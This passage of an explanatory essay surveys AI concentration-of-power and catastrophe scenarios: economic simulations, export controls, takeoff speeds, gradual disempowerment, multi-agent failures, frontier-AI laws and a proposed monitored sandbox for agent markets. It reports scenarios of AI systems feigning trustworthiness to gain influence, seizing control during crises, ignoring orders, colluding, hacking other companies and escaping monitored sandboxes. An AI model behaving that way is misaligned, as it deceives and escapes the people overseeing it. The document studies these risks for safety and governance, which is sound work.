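|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The lead widened in nearly four fifths of the runs, but many of these leads were modest. In the runs where the lead widened but did not reach a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead widened.

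Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. The hardware loop drove another 80. The flywheel drove only 2, mainly because growing deployment soon used up the available hardware. Sytsma's summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one.

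These shares depend heavily on the ranges he chose. He drew the parameter that determines whether there is an intelligence explosion uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, and counted every value above zero as an explosion, so about 62.5 per cent of the runs, or 2,500, would have had one by assumption. Roughly 78 per cent of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the rest. Comparing those two rates is more useful than the overall share, which is weak evidence of how likely these outcomes are.

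Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", combined limits on the leader's access to advanced computing with efforts to slow its hardware production. When there was an intelligence explosion, the strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in only 11.5 per cent of cases, or about 25 per cent if the follower began early. A milder policy of limiting the use of the leader's AI in other countries almost never worked in these cases.

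Without an intelligence explosion, full-stack denial was far more effective. The weakest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 30 per cent of cases and the strongest in 93 per cent, although these results come from only about 80 runs. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with an intelligence explosion well, but in the runs without one, tripling the policy's strength also roughly tripled its success rate, and a moderate delay made the strongest version only slightly less effective.

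The model's most important assumption is that AI can fully replace human labour, so a shortage of workers never limits the leader, which can keep expanding by running more AI. If some jobs still needed people, each additional AI would add less to output. Sytsma shows that the leader could still gain a decisive advantage in that case, but the gap would probably develop differently and at a different speed. He also assumes that AI reliably does what its operators intend, that savings rates stay fixed, and that the strength of each feedback never changes. The model leaves out war, alliances and most trade between the blocs, so it can't represent several of Davidson's objections.

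Within these limits, an intelligence explosion is enough to keep a lead widening, but it isn't necessary. A slow takeoff doesn't rule out centralisation, because a country could pull ahead over 15 or 20 years by reinvesting its income in hardware. But this was rare in the simulations, and followers had much more time to prevent it.

### What export controls do to diffusion

Governments already try to slow the spread of AI by restricting exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, first issued controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) built on them. The controls apply to foreign companies as well as to destinations. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), exporters need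 a licence to supply a company headquartered in a country under an American arms embargo, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere.

Chinese companies get around this by renting computing power in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Since 19 November 2026, American rules have required a licence for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, in The Vanguard USA, puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

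These controls slow the spread of hardware much more than the spread of ideas. A Chinese laboratory can still read published research and train a model on another model's answers, but with few chips it can't run many copies of that model. The technology gap might therefore close while the gaps in hardware and deployment stayed wide, and the hardware loop could then keep increasing the leader's income advantage.

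The controls might also fail to hold back a rival that is good at building and using AI on a large scale. Sytsma suggests that China could gain an economic advantage through deployment and infrastructure without having the best models, so controls on frontier AI may be "necessary but not sufficient". The controls also give China a strong reason to develop its own chips, which would weaken American control over the supply. Sytsma's simulations don't show how well American controls would work, because they test a follower's attempts to restrain the leader, not the reverse.

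To outgrow the rest of the world, a leader would have to restrict sales not only of chips but also of AI services, robots and the knowledge of how to make them, even to friendly countries. Current American controls don't do this. They could help the United States and its allies outgrow China, but they would do little to help the United States outgrow Germany or Japan, whose companies can buy the same chips and use the same models.

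## How the main risks change with the speed and spread of AI

The risks most worth preparing for depend on how fast AI improves and how many people or systems control it. If a leader disabled its rivals within weeks, other people would have little time to object, but they would have many chances if it outgrew its rivals over 20 years instead. If nobody pulled ahead, the danger could come from what thousands of AI systems and their owners did to one another.

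In a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch sorts scenarios by the speed of takeoff and by whether there is one AI-enabled superpower or several. The table below uses a similar grid, but counts the actors in control, because a single office may control thousands of AI systems.

| Takeoff and control | Harms that lead | Warning | Chance to correct mistakes |
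|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, few | A misaligned system takes over, or the controllers of an obedient one do | Weeks or months, perhaps with no visible sign | Almost none once the system or its controllers can resist removal |
| Fast, many | Conflicts escalate at machine speed, and new weapons spread before defences | Small incidents, with little time to act on them | Some actors may survive another's mistake, unless the damage reaches everyone |
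| Slow, few | Rulers or company heads stop needing other people's cooperation | Years of visible change in policing, law and ownership | Good while people can still strike, vote or refuse orders, and poor afterwards |
| Slow, many | People gradually lose influence, and some users do great harm | Years of small signs that look like ordinary business or politics | Single mistakes are easy to fix, but the overall direction is hard to change |

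These are tendencies, and the world could move from one row to another. For example, a war among many states might leave one winner, or a slow takeoff might speed up once AI did most of the research.

Speed matters partly because people and institutions don't speed up along with technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

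### One system and one chance

If AI improves quickly and one project controls the result, nearly everything depends on whether the system is aligned and what its controllers want. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail on a small scale and fixing it. Suppose an AI has a serious fault, and its developers have an even chance of noticing it in each generation. Over five generations, they would have a 97 per cent chance of finding it. If there were only one generation before the system became too powerful to switch off, their chance would be 50 per cent. Extra generations wouldn't help if the system behaved well until it was too powerful to switch off.

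Paul Christiano explains in *What failure looks like* (2019) how training might accidentally produce an AI that seeks influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and an AI that wanted influence would have a reason to score well because developers give more work and power to systems that do. If developers then favoured systems that seemed trustworthy, they might mainly reward skill at seeming trustworthy. Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen, but finds it very plausible as the default outcome. One reason for hope is that training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending.

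He mostly has in mind a world where many organisations already use AI. In a very fast takeoff, he expects the same problems to arise inside a single laboratory.

In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agrees that people have a better chance of understanding each AI if there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each deployment. For example, a laboratory with 500 safety researchers could assign all of them to a single system, but only one to each of 500 systems. If takeoff lasted only weeks, however, even 500 researchers might not learn enough in time.

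The few who control AI, or the AI itself, might also make their arrangements permanent, an outcome known as lock-in. Dictatorships have often changed course when a dictator died and the successors disagreed. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, explains why an AGI might remove this source of change. It would not age, it could preserve a detailed record of its makers' values, and its operators might be able to reset it if its goals drifted. A government that used such systems to enforce its laws could pursue the same aims for centuries. This would protect good aims as well as bad ones, but even well-meaning rulers can be wrong, and a government that had locked in its values in 1800 might still permit slavery.

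A slow takeoff in which few people control AI could also end with a small group seizing power, for instance through the AI-enabled coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. But soldiers, officials and voters would take several years to lose their influence, and could use what remained of it to demand safeguards.

### A slow loss of control

In Christiano's more gradual scenario, harm can come from AI that pursues the wrong goals, even if no AI secretly seeks power. Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly, and these often differ from what people want. An AI that a police force uses to reduce reported crime might prevent burglaries, but it might also discourage victims from reporting them. The police could respond by surveying people about how safe they feel, but the AI could then learn to make them feel safer without reducing crime.

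For a while, people would correct such problems by choosing better measures. As the systems grew more complex, choosing the measures would become too hard for unaided people, so they would hand that job to AI too and judge the results by some other easy measure. Investors, for example, might end up with advisers who were very good at convincing them that their money had changed the world.

Christiano thinks there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would be getting richer, and manipulation would look much like the corporate lobbying they already know. A country that slowed its use of AI would fall behind economically and militarily.

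If some of the systems were seeking influence, this slow decline could end suddenly. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster might cause a few automated systems to fail, and their failures would put others in situations nobody had trained them for. Systems that had behaved well because good behaviour brought them influence might now gain more by seizing it. Generals could find that their automated forces ignored orders. Smaller failures might have warned people of the danger, but Christiano points out that if engineers fixed each one quickly, people might not see a medium-sized failure before one that was too large to survive.

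*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control even without a coordinated bid for power by AI. People influence the economy, culture and the state deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national output goes to labour. If AI replaced that labour, most people would lose their main source of income and with it much of their influence over what the economy produces.

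Ball makes a similar argument about rulers who no longer need soldiers or taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one part of society could make it harder to prevent losses elsewhere. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profited from automation could spend those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Favourable laws would then increase their profits further. Firms and workers might also stop investing in skills that they expected AI to take over, which would make the change happen sooner.

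People could lose influence in this way while becoming richer. Suppose they direct 99 per cent of spending and AI systems direct 1 per cent. If human spending grows by 3 per cent a year and AI spending by 30 per cent, after 20 years people will spend about 80 per cent more but direct only 48 per cent of the total. After 30 years their share will be 8 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

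*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. But mass unemployment might lead to unrest, or to laws that cut off the investment AI companies depend on. The slower the process, the more opportunities there are for such an interruption.

Gradual loss of control has no obvious single fault to repair. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), it is typically unintentional and involves many agents, so much of the work of managing it has to happen after developers release their systems. This includes managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are still met.

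### How firms could hand over control one decision at a time

A furniture maker might sell a table for £100 that costs £95 to make. A software company then offers an AI that sets prices and orders timber without waiting for a manager, which saves £4 a table. The furniture maker's competitors buy it and lower their price to £96. A later version also chooses suppliers and negotiates contracts. It saves another £3 a table, and the price falls to £93.

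| | Price of a table | Profit with neither version | Profit with the first version | Profit with the later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | £100 | £5 | – | – |
| After competitors buy the first version | £96 | £1 | £5 | – |
| After they buy the later version | £93 | −£2 | £2 | £5 |

At each step, buying the software is the sensible choice. The owners end up with the same £5 profit they started with, customers pay £7 less, and nobody at the firm chooses its suppliers any more. An owner who brought the managers back would lose £2 on every table.

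If the timber merchant, the haulier and the bank do the same, their AIs can agree a contract in seconds, and a firm that waits a day for human approval misses the best offers. If automation also lowers wages, households buy fewer tables, and the furniture maker's AI finds more orders for shelving in automated warehouses. It switches to shelving, as a human manager would have done. The economy then makes less for people, though nobody decided that it should. A government could require human approval, but its firms would then lose exports to countries that didn't.

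Critch takes a similar process much further in a story he calls the "production web". Companies in mining, construction and other industries automate their management, then their engineering, until they can trade and build without outside help. They settle their accounts in digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. By the time people are sure that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies and can't shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

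Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks and regulators that try to keep up, and the ending is the same each time. He compares the process to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Similarly, one firm's refusal to automate would do little to change the economy's direction if the others kept automating.

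Misalignment, as well as automation, contributes to the ending. A firm whose AI was loyal to its shareholders would also automate everything and join the web, but it would still use its profits as the shareholders wished. Critch's companies don't, because their real objectives are learned parameters that nobody fully understands. Even loyal AI would leave people without shares badly off, and it wouldn't stop firms from using up air and water that nobody owned.

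The story also requires governments to lose the ability to seize the factories by force. In one version, they could seize them only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Extinction requires much stronger assumptions than the early steps in the furniture example, which need only ordinary competition.

### Misuse, conflict and collusion

When many people have powerful AI, a few of them may want to use it for mass murder. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, considers bioweapons and cyberattacks especially worrying in the near term, because they could do great damage and the barriers to their spread are falling. Suppose each person with a dangerous system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it for mass murder in a given year. The yearly chance of at least one attack is then 0.01 per cent with ten such people and 63 per cent with 100,000. Wide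 access would also help defenders, but in a fast takeoff an attacker might have a design for a new virus long before anybody could manufacture a vaccine.

AI agents can also do harm when nobody intends it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways in which groups of agents fail:

- Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two rescue drones search one valley and leave the next unsearched.
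- Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when fishing companies' agents compete until no fish are left.
- Collusion occurs when agents cooperate though people want them to compete, as when sellers' agents all keep prices high.

Aligning each agent with its user would not prevent conflict. If two countries want the same territory, their military AIs will pursue opposing aims even if each is perfectly aligned with its own country. Small errors can also add up as agents pass work to one another. If each of 20 agents in a chain has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a mistake, about 18 per cent of jobs will contain at least one. Hammond and colleagues warn that developers still test AI systems mostly in isolation, so they may miss such failures before release.

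Conflict becomes more dangerous as it speeds up. In what Critch calls a "flash war", two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation if attacked. One system falsely reports an attack, and the response kills everyone. He describes one version in which machines retaliate automatically and another in which people choose to retaliate because they trust the report and have promised to respond. A slower war would allow more time to discover the error or negotiate.

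He also imagines the production web forming in little more than a year. Within two months of a software release, dozens of automated organisations are arranging business deals. By day 150 they work with almost every major company, and in the second year they start to cover the Earth with factories. People who notice the danger have to organise against a system that gives nearly everyone free goods.

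AI systems might also fight humanity. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein asks why the two sides wouldn't make a deal, since war destroys things that both could use. Suppose they are competing for resources worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. If they agree that each has an even chance of winning, each expects to gain 40 from war, so both would prefer an equal split. But if the AIs put their chance of winning at 70 per cent and people put their own at 60 per cent, the AIs will want at least 60 and the people at least 50, so no division of the 100 will satisfy both. Such disagreements are likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before.

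Even an acceptable deal might not last if AI were improving quickly. If the AIs' chance of winning a war would rise from 50 to 90 per cent within a year, people might not believe the AIs' promise to keep to an equal split, and might fight while they still had an even chance. Countries at war have sometimes limited the fighting by sparing each other's cities or treating prisoners well, but AIs may have no cities to protect and no soldiers who could be captured. Goldstein thinks the same reasoning applies to one superintelligent agent, a swarm of copies or a union of different AIs, provided people and AIs have comparable power. AIs that were vastly stronger would not need to bargain, so a fast takeoff might leave little time to make a deal.

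### How different views of AI select different risks

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) describes three perspectives on advanced AI, each emphasising different dangers. In the superintelligence perspective, one or a few agents become vastly more capable than everyone else. The main dangers are that such an agent is misaligned or that developers neglect safety while racing to build it. People who take this view have reason to focus on the few laboratories most likely to build such an agent and on who should control it.

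In the ecology perspective, AI is a varied population of agents, services and automated companies, as Hanson and Drexler expect. People might lose their place in the economy without a superintelligence ever taking over. In the general-purpose technology perspective, AI is like steam power or electricity. Even fairly ordinary AI could increase inequality, make surveillance cheaper or help a country find its enemy's nuclear submarines. A frightened government might then be more willing to strike first.

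Structural risks arise from the situation people are in. Dafoe thinks people often overlook them because they look for either misuse, where somebody intends harm, or an accident that a more careful developer could have prevented. The internal combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, bombing campaigns and climate change, but no single inventor or driver could have prevented these effects by being more careful.

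Dafoe allows readers to draw on more than one perspective. Someone who mainly fears a single superintelligence should still care about international tension, because it affects how carefully governments build one. Similarly, he notes, discouraging smoking can save more lives from cancer than investing in chemotherapy. The perspectives can mislead people who mistake them for forecasts. Someone who studies only the leading laboratory will find dangers there, even if the greater danger is how thousands of ordinary firms use its products.

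Researchers' opinions had already become divided by 2020. That August, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reported the results in June 2021.

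Respondents' median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of five scenarios: a single hostile superintelligence, each of Christiano's two scenarios, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20 per cent. Respondents disagreed widely, and every scenario received an estimate of 70 per cent or more from at least one of them. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (complete certainty).

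Of those who replied, 69 per cent had lowered their estimate for the single superintelligence since entering the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett caution that some may simply have come to think that another catastrophe would happen first. The survey is useful as history, but it predates ChatGPT and today's agents, and it doesn't show how likely any catastrophe is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a later survey of AI scientists published by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2024, did ask about the overall danger. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

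### Whether many superintelligences would be safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good result. If many survive, about a tenth of them should be aligned and could defend human interests. People might also form alliances with some of the unaligned ones, as small countries do with larger ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore tentatively prefer many superintelligences to one.

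This depends on the systems' chances of being aligned being independent. The table shows three possibilities for a population of 1,000.

| What the systems share | Average number aligned | Chance that none is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects alignment | 100 | Almost zero |
| Each of five developers makes 200 copies of its own system | 100 | 59% |
| All have the same design, which is either aligned or not | 100 | 90% |

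An average of 100 of the 1,000 systems are aligned in every row, but in the last row this comes from a 10 per cent chance that all are aligned and a 90 per cent chance that none is. Humanity's odds are then the same as with a single system. If five developers build the 1,000 systems, the number of independent chances at alignment is much closer to five than to 1,000, and it may be lower than five if the developers copy one another's training methods.

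Kim and colleagues found that today's models often make the same mistakes, though this doesn't prove that they would share hidden aims. Shared flaws would be hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when similar agents fail together, their failure can look like genuine agreement. If 1,000 similar AIs approve a dangerous plan, the person in charge may think it has passed 1,000 independent checks.

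Even if 100 of the 1,000 AI systems were aligned, they might not be able to prevent a catastrophe. They would have a good chance if defence were easy, or if the other 900 disagreed so much that some needed the aligned systems as allies. But the chance would be poor if any single system could release a virus that killed everyone. If each of the 900 independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 59 per cent.

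Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that long wars between superintelligences could also kill people who had no part in them. They accept that gambling once on a single system might be safer if such wars were likely enough. Their preference for many systems is reasonable if the systems differ, none can easily destroy the world, and conflict is rare, but nobody knows whether those conditions would hold.

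### Whether competition would wear away human values

The aligned systems' share of resources might also shrink because they use some of their resources to care for people. Suppose AIs that reinvest everything double their resources each year, while aligned AIs, which spend some on people, increase theirs by 90 per cent. The aligned systems' share would fall from 10 to 5 per cent in about 15 years, even if no one attacked them. Dafoe uses the term "value erosion" for the general problem that competition can push people to give up things they value if those things make them less competitive.

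Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a future that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land. Farming societies were therefore larger and tended to win fights over territory, so hunter-gatherers had to move, take up farming or die.

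Assadi sees three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban advantageous but harmful practices, countries could agree to avoid them, or defence could become so easy that each community could ignore its competitors. If each condition has a 50 per cent chance of arising when the ones before it have not, the chance that none arises is 12.5 per cent. For that chance to fall to 1 per cent, each condition would need a chance of about 78 per cent. Assadi thinks one might reasonably believe that an evolutionary future is inevitable if none of the three arises. Anyone who believes this can dismiss such a future only with considerable confidence that at least one will arise.

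But competition doesn't always make competitors alike or ruthless. Plankton compete fiercely in fairly uniform seawater, yet many species coexist. When one becomes very common, other species gain by exploiting its weaknesses. Human kindness and fairness also evolved under competition, partly because groups whose members trusted one another did better. AIs that had to deal with each other repeatedly might learn to keep promises and punish cheating for similar reasons.

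AIs are more likely to cooperate if they have roughly equal power, remember how others have behaved and can gain from trade. An AI much stronger than all the others combined would have less need to cooperate. People follow simple rules partly because they can't calculate every consequence, so AIs that could predict exactly when cheating would benefit them might have no use for a general habit of honesty.

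Even a cooperative society of AIs might not protect people. According to the argument from evolution, AIs would treat useful partners well, but people might no longer be useful to them. Humans, for example, cooperate with one another on a vast scale but still keep billions of animals in factory farms.

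## Governing many developers and agents instead of one

When AI capability is spread across many developers and agents, a regulator first has to decide what to inspect. If a single laboratory were about to build the only AI that mattered, the regulator could station its inspectors there. Suppose instead that a small firm downloads an open-weight model, trains it further and sells it as a purchasing agent. A wholesaler uses the agent to look for cheap medicines. The agent hires two more agents from other companies, and together the three break into a hospital's stock records. A regulator might have stepped in at several points before the break-in.

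### What a regulator could regulate

| Target | What it catches | What it misses when capability is spread |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Dangerous abilities that tests can find before release | Abilities that appear only when agents work together, and changes that others make to open weights |
| The developer | Careless or dishonest practice at known companies, including with unreleased models | Small firms, developers beyond the regulator's reach, and often governments |
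| Computing power | Large training runs, and very large numbers of agents running at once | Small, efficient models and agents on ordinary hardware |
| The deployer | Harmful uses in a known setting, such as a bank or hospital | Criminals, anonymous users, and harm that no single deployer could foresee |
| Interactions between agents | Collusion, chain reactions and combined abilities | Agents outside the monitored network |

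In the medicines case, tests of the original model might have found nothing wrong, because the small firm's later training could have removed its safeguards. That training might have needed only a few chips for a few days, so nobody watching large data centres would have noticed it. The wholesaler is easy to find and can pay damages, but it asked only for cheap medicines. Together, the three agents' messages would have shown the plan taking shape, but each company could see only some of them.

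A regulator that fears one project pulling ahead should look mainly at developers and computing power, since the leader might never release its best model. Computing power is fairly easy to find because a few companies own most of it. Controls on it could stay useful even if training became cheap, since running a million agents at once would still take a large data centre. But these controls would do little about a single agent running on an ordinary computer.

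Interactions are the hardest of these to regulate, for reasons set out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). An insurer that runs every agent in its own claims department can change or stop them all. When several companies' agents interact in a shared marketplace, each company controls only its own agents and depends on rules the companies have agreed. On the open internet there may be no common rules and nobody to enforce them, so for some risks no existing body can act.

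### Whom the current laws cover

Legislators have so far focused on the developers of large models. The European Union and three American states define those models partly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three state laws, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares them with the EU's AI Act.

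| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic duties apply from | 10²³ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Heavier duties apply from | 10²⁵, or when the EU's AI Office designates a model | Above 10²⁶, if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |
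| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | Same as New York |
| Independent checks | In a voluntary code, with exceptions | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit |
| Largest penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

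The California and New York laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and report serious incidents. Legislators in both states considered compulsory outside checks but dropped them. At the end of 2026, only the EU's rules and California's are in force.

The penalties differ greatly. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns $3 million in about 80 minutes, while the EU could fine it up to $600 million. However, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the American laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) therefore describes them as a national standard in practice.

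California's AI safety law did not cover the hack by OpenAI's agents, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, calls the omission a mistake. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is closely modelled on California's law, shows how such a gap can arise. Most of its categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining one requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents could break into another company's computers without meeting any of these conditions.

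Legislators also assumed that a catastrophe would be one event. The Illinois law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving a frontier model. A thousand break-ins costing $2 million each would do twice that much damage, but none would meet the definition, and neither would a gradual loss of human influence.

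A government could also escape these rules. The Illinois law defines developers as only people and nongovernmental bodies, and it excludes the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk. The law would therefore not cover a president who replaced officials with obedient AI, although it might cover the companies that built the systems.

The laws may still be a reasonable start. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that California risked locking in bad rules if it acted early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if it waited. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, but requires them to disclose evidence about the risks and gives the government ways to check it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster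 than detailed rules can. But this evidence comes only from developers the law covers, so even if officials learn a great deal about those companies, they could know almost nothing about thousands of others.

### How long compute thresholds can work

Officials use compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. The method works only while dangerous abilities require large training runs. Davidson and Houlden assume that software improves by a factor of 3.2 each year. If training became more efficient at that rate, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁴ in four. A model with that ability would then fall below both the American threshold and the higher of the EU's two thresholds.

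Thresholds may last longer than this suggests. In experiments, Gundlach found that most past efficiency gains came from innovations that help large models more than small ones. Society might also have better defences by the time a small model acquires a given ability. According to CSIS, officials might raise a threshold if models above it go for months without serious incidents, or lower it if smaller models catch up.

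CSIS cites Epoch AI's list from May 2026, which had three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Many developers keep their training compute secret, so the true numbers are probably higher. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold may therefore eventually cover many ordinary models while missing dangerous ones trained efficiently enough to stay below it.

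Legislators have also tried other ways to regulate small models. An early version of New York's bill covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's answers, if their training compute cost at least $5 million. This was probably a response to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Developers could have avoided the rule by finding another way to make a small model powerful, and the final law dropped it. Michigan's proposed law instead uses a developer's total spending on all its models over a year, which would include the many failed experiments that led to a cheap, successful model.

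Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill, in 2024, arguing that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". The EU's power to designate a smaller model partly answers this objection, but the AI Office has to learn about the model first. Designation also doesn't address what many smaller models could do together. For example, ten models trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations each would all stay below the EU's higher threshold.

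The revenue test creates another gap. If a leading company went quiet, as Kokotajlo imagined, and earned less than $500 million a year, the heavier American rules wouldn't apply to it even if it trained a model with 10²⁷ operations. Models that large developers use internally will get better scrutiny, since Illinois will require those developers to report on the models' risks every three months.

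### Safeguards for a market of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes rules for the places where agents meet. Its safeguards have four layers:

- **Market design:** Agents trade in a "sandbox", a network that connects to the internet, banks and power grids only through monitored gateways. A permanent log records their actions, and circuit breakers slow or stop trading if, for example, messages between agents suddenly multiply.
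- **Agent safety:** Each agent has to pass tests before entering and resist attempts to hijack it. An authorised person must be able to stop it, along with any work it has passed to other agents.
- **Monitoring:** Independent overseers look for collusion, sudden jumps in collective ability and concentrations of power. They keep some alarm levels secret so that agents can't stay just below them.
- **Regulation:** Courts, insurers and standards bodies deal with harm from outside the market, and governments can tax anyone who accumulates dangerous amounts of computing power.

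These safeguards would give several chances to stop the medicines break-in. The purchasing agent would have registered as a buyer, so the network would not let it run hacking tools. If it hired an agent that could, its request would go through a monitored gateway. The agents might also have to deposit money before taking on risky work, which they would lose if an investigation found they had caused harm.

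The paper also borrows rules from economics. An agent that filled a shared database with repetitive text would make it slower and less accurate for everyone else, so it would pay a fee that rose with the amount of repetition. Tiny charges on messages could discourage agents from sending millions of requests. These charges would also affect useful work, and nobody knows how to price most of the harm that agents might do to each other.

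The layers protect against one another's failures only if they fail for different reasons. Four layers that each independently missed 10 per cent of dangerous plans would together miss one in 10,000, but they would miss one in ten if a shared weakness meant they all missed the same ones. Kim and colleagues found that models tend to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, so shared weaknesses are likely if AI does much of the checking. Human reviewers might catch some of these errors, but spending five minutes on each of just 1 per cent of a million daily transactions would take about 100 people working full-time.

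A larger problem is persuading people to use the sandbox. It is valuable only if agents inside it can affect the outside world, but any connection that lets them do so could also let them escape. Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so competitors that skip them could undercut those that don't. The paper suggests safety certificates that customers would pay extra for. That might work for a hospital choosing a supplier, but a criminal could run an uncertified agent on the open internet.

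### Who answers for an agent

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes giving every agent an unforgeable cryptographic identity, which a central directory would link to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. If an agent created another, the new one would inherit this link. After a break-in, investigators could trace the chain of instructions back to a person or company, and the directory could cancel the identities of the agents responsible.

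Identifying the agents wouldn't settle who should pay for the harm. The wholesaler gave the purchasing agent its task, the small firm altered the model, and another company owned the agent that entered the hospital's system. Each could reasonably say that the harm depended on someone else's decision. The paper compares the problem to company law, which can hold a firm responsible without working out which employee caused the damage. A court could do something similar with a stable group of agents, but it would be much harder with three agents that had never worked together before and wouldn't again.

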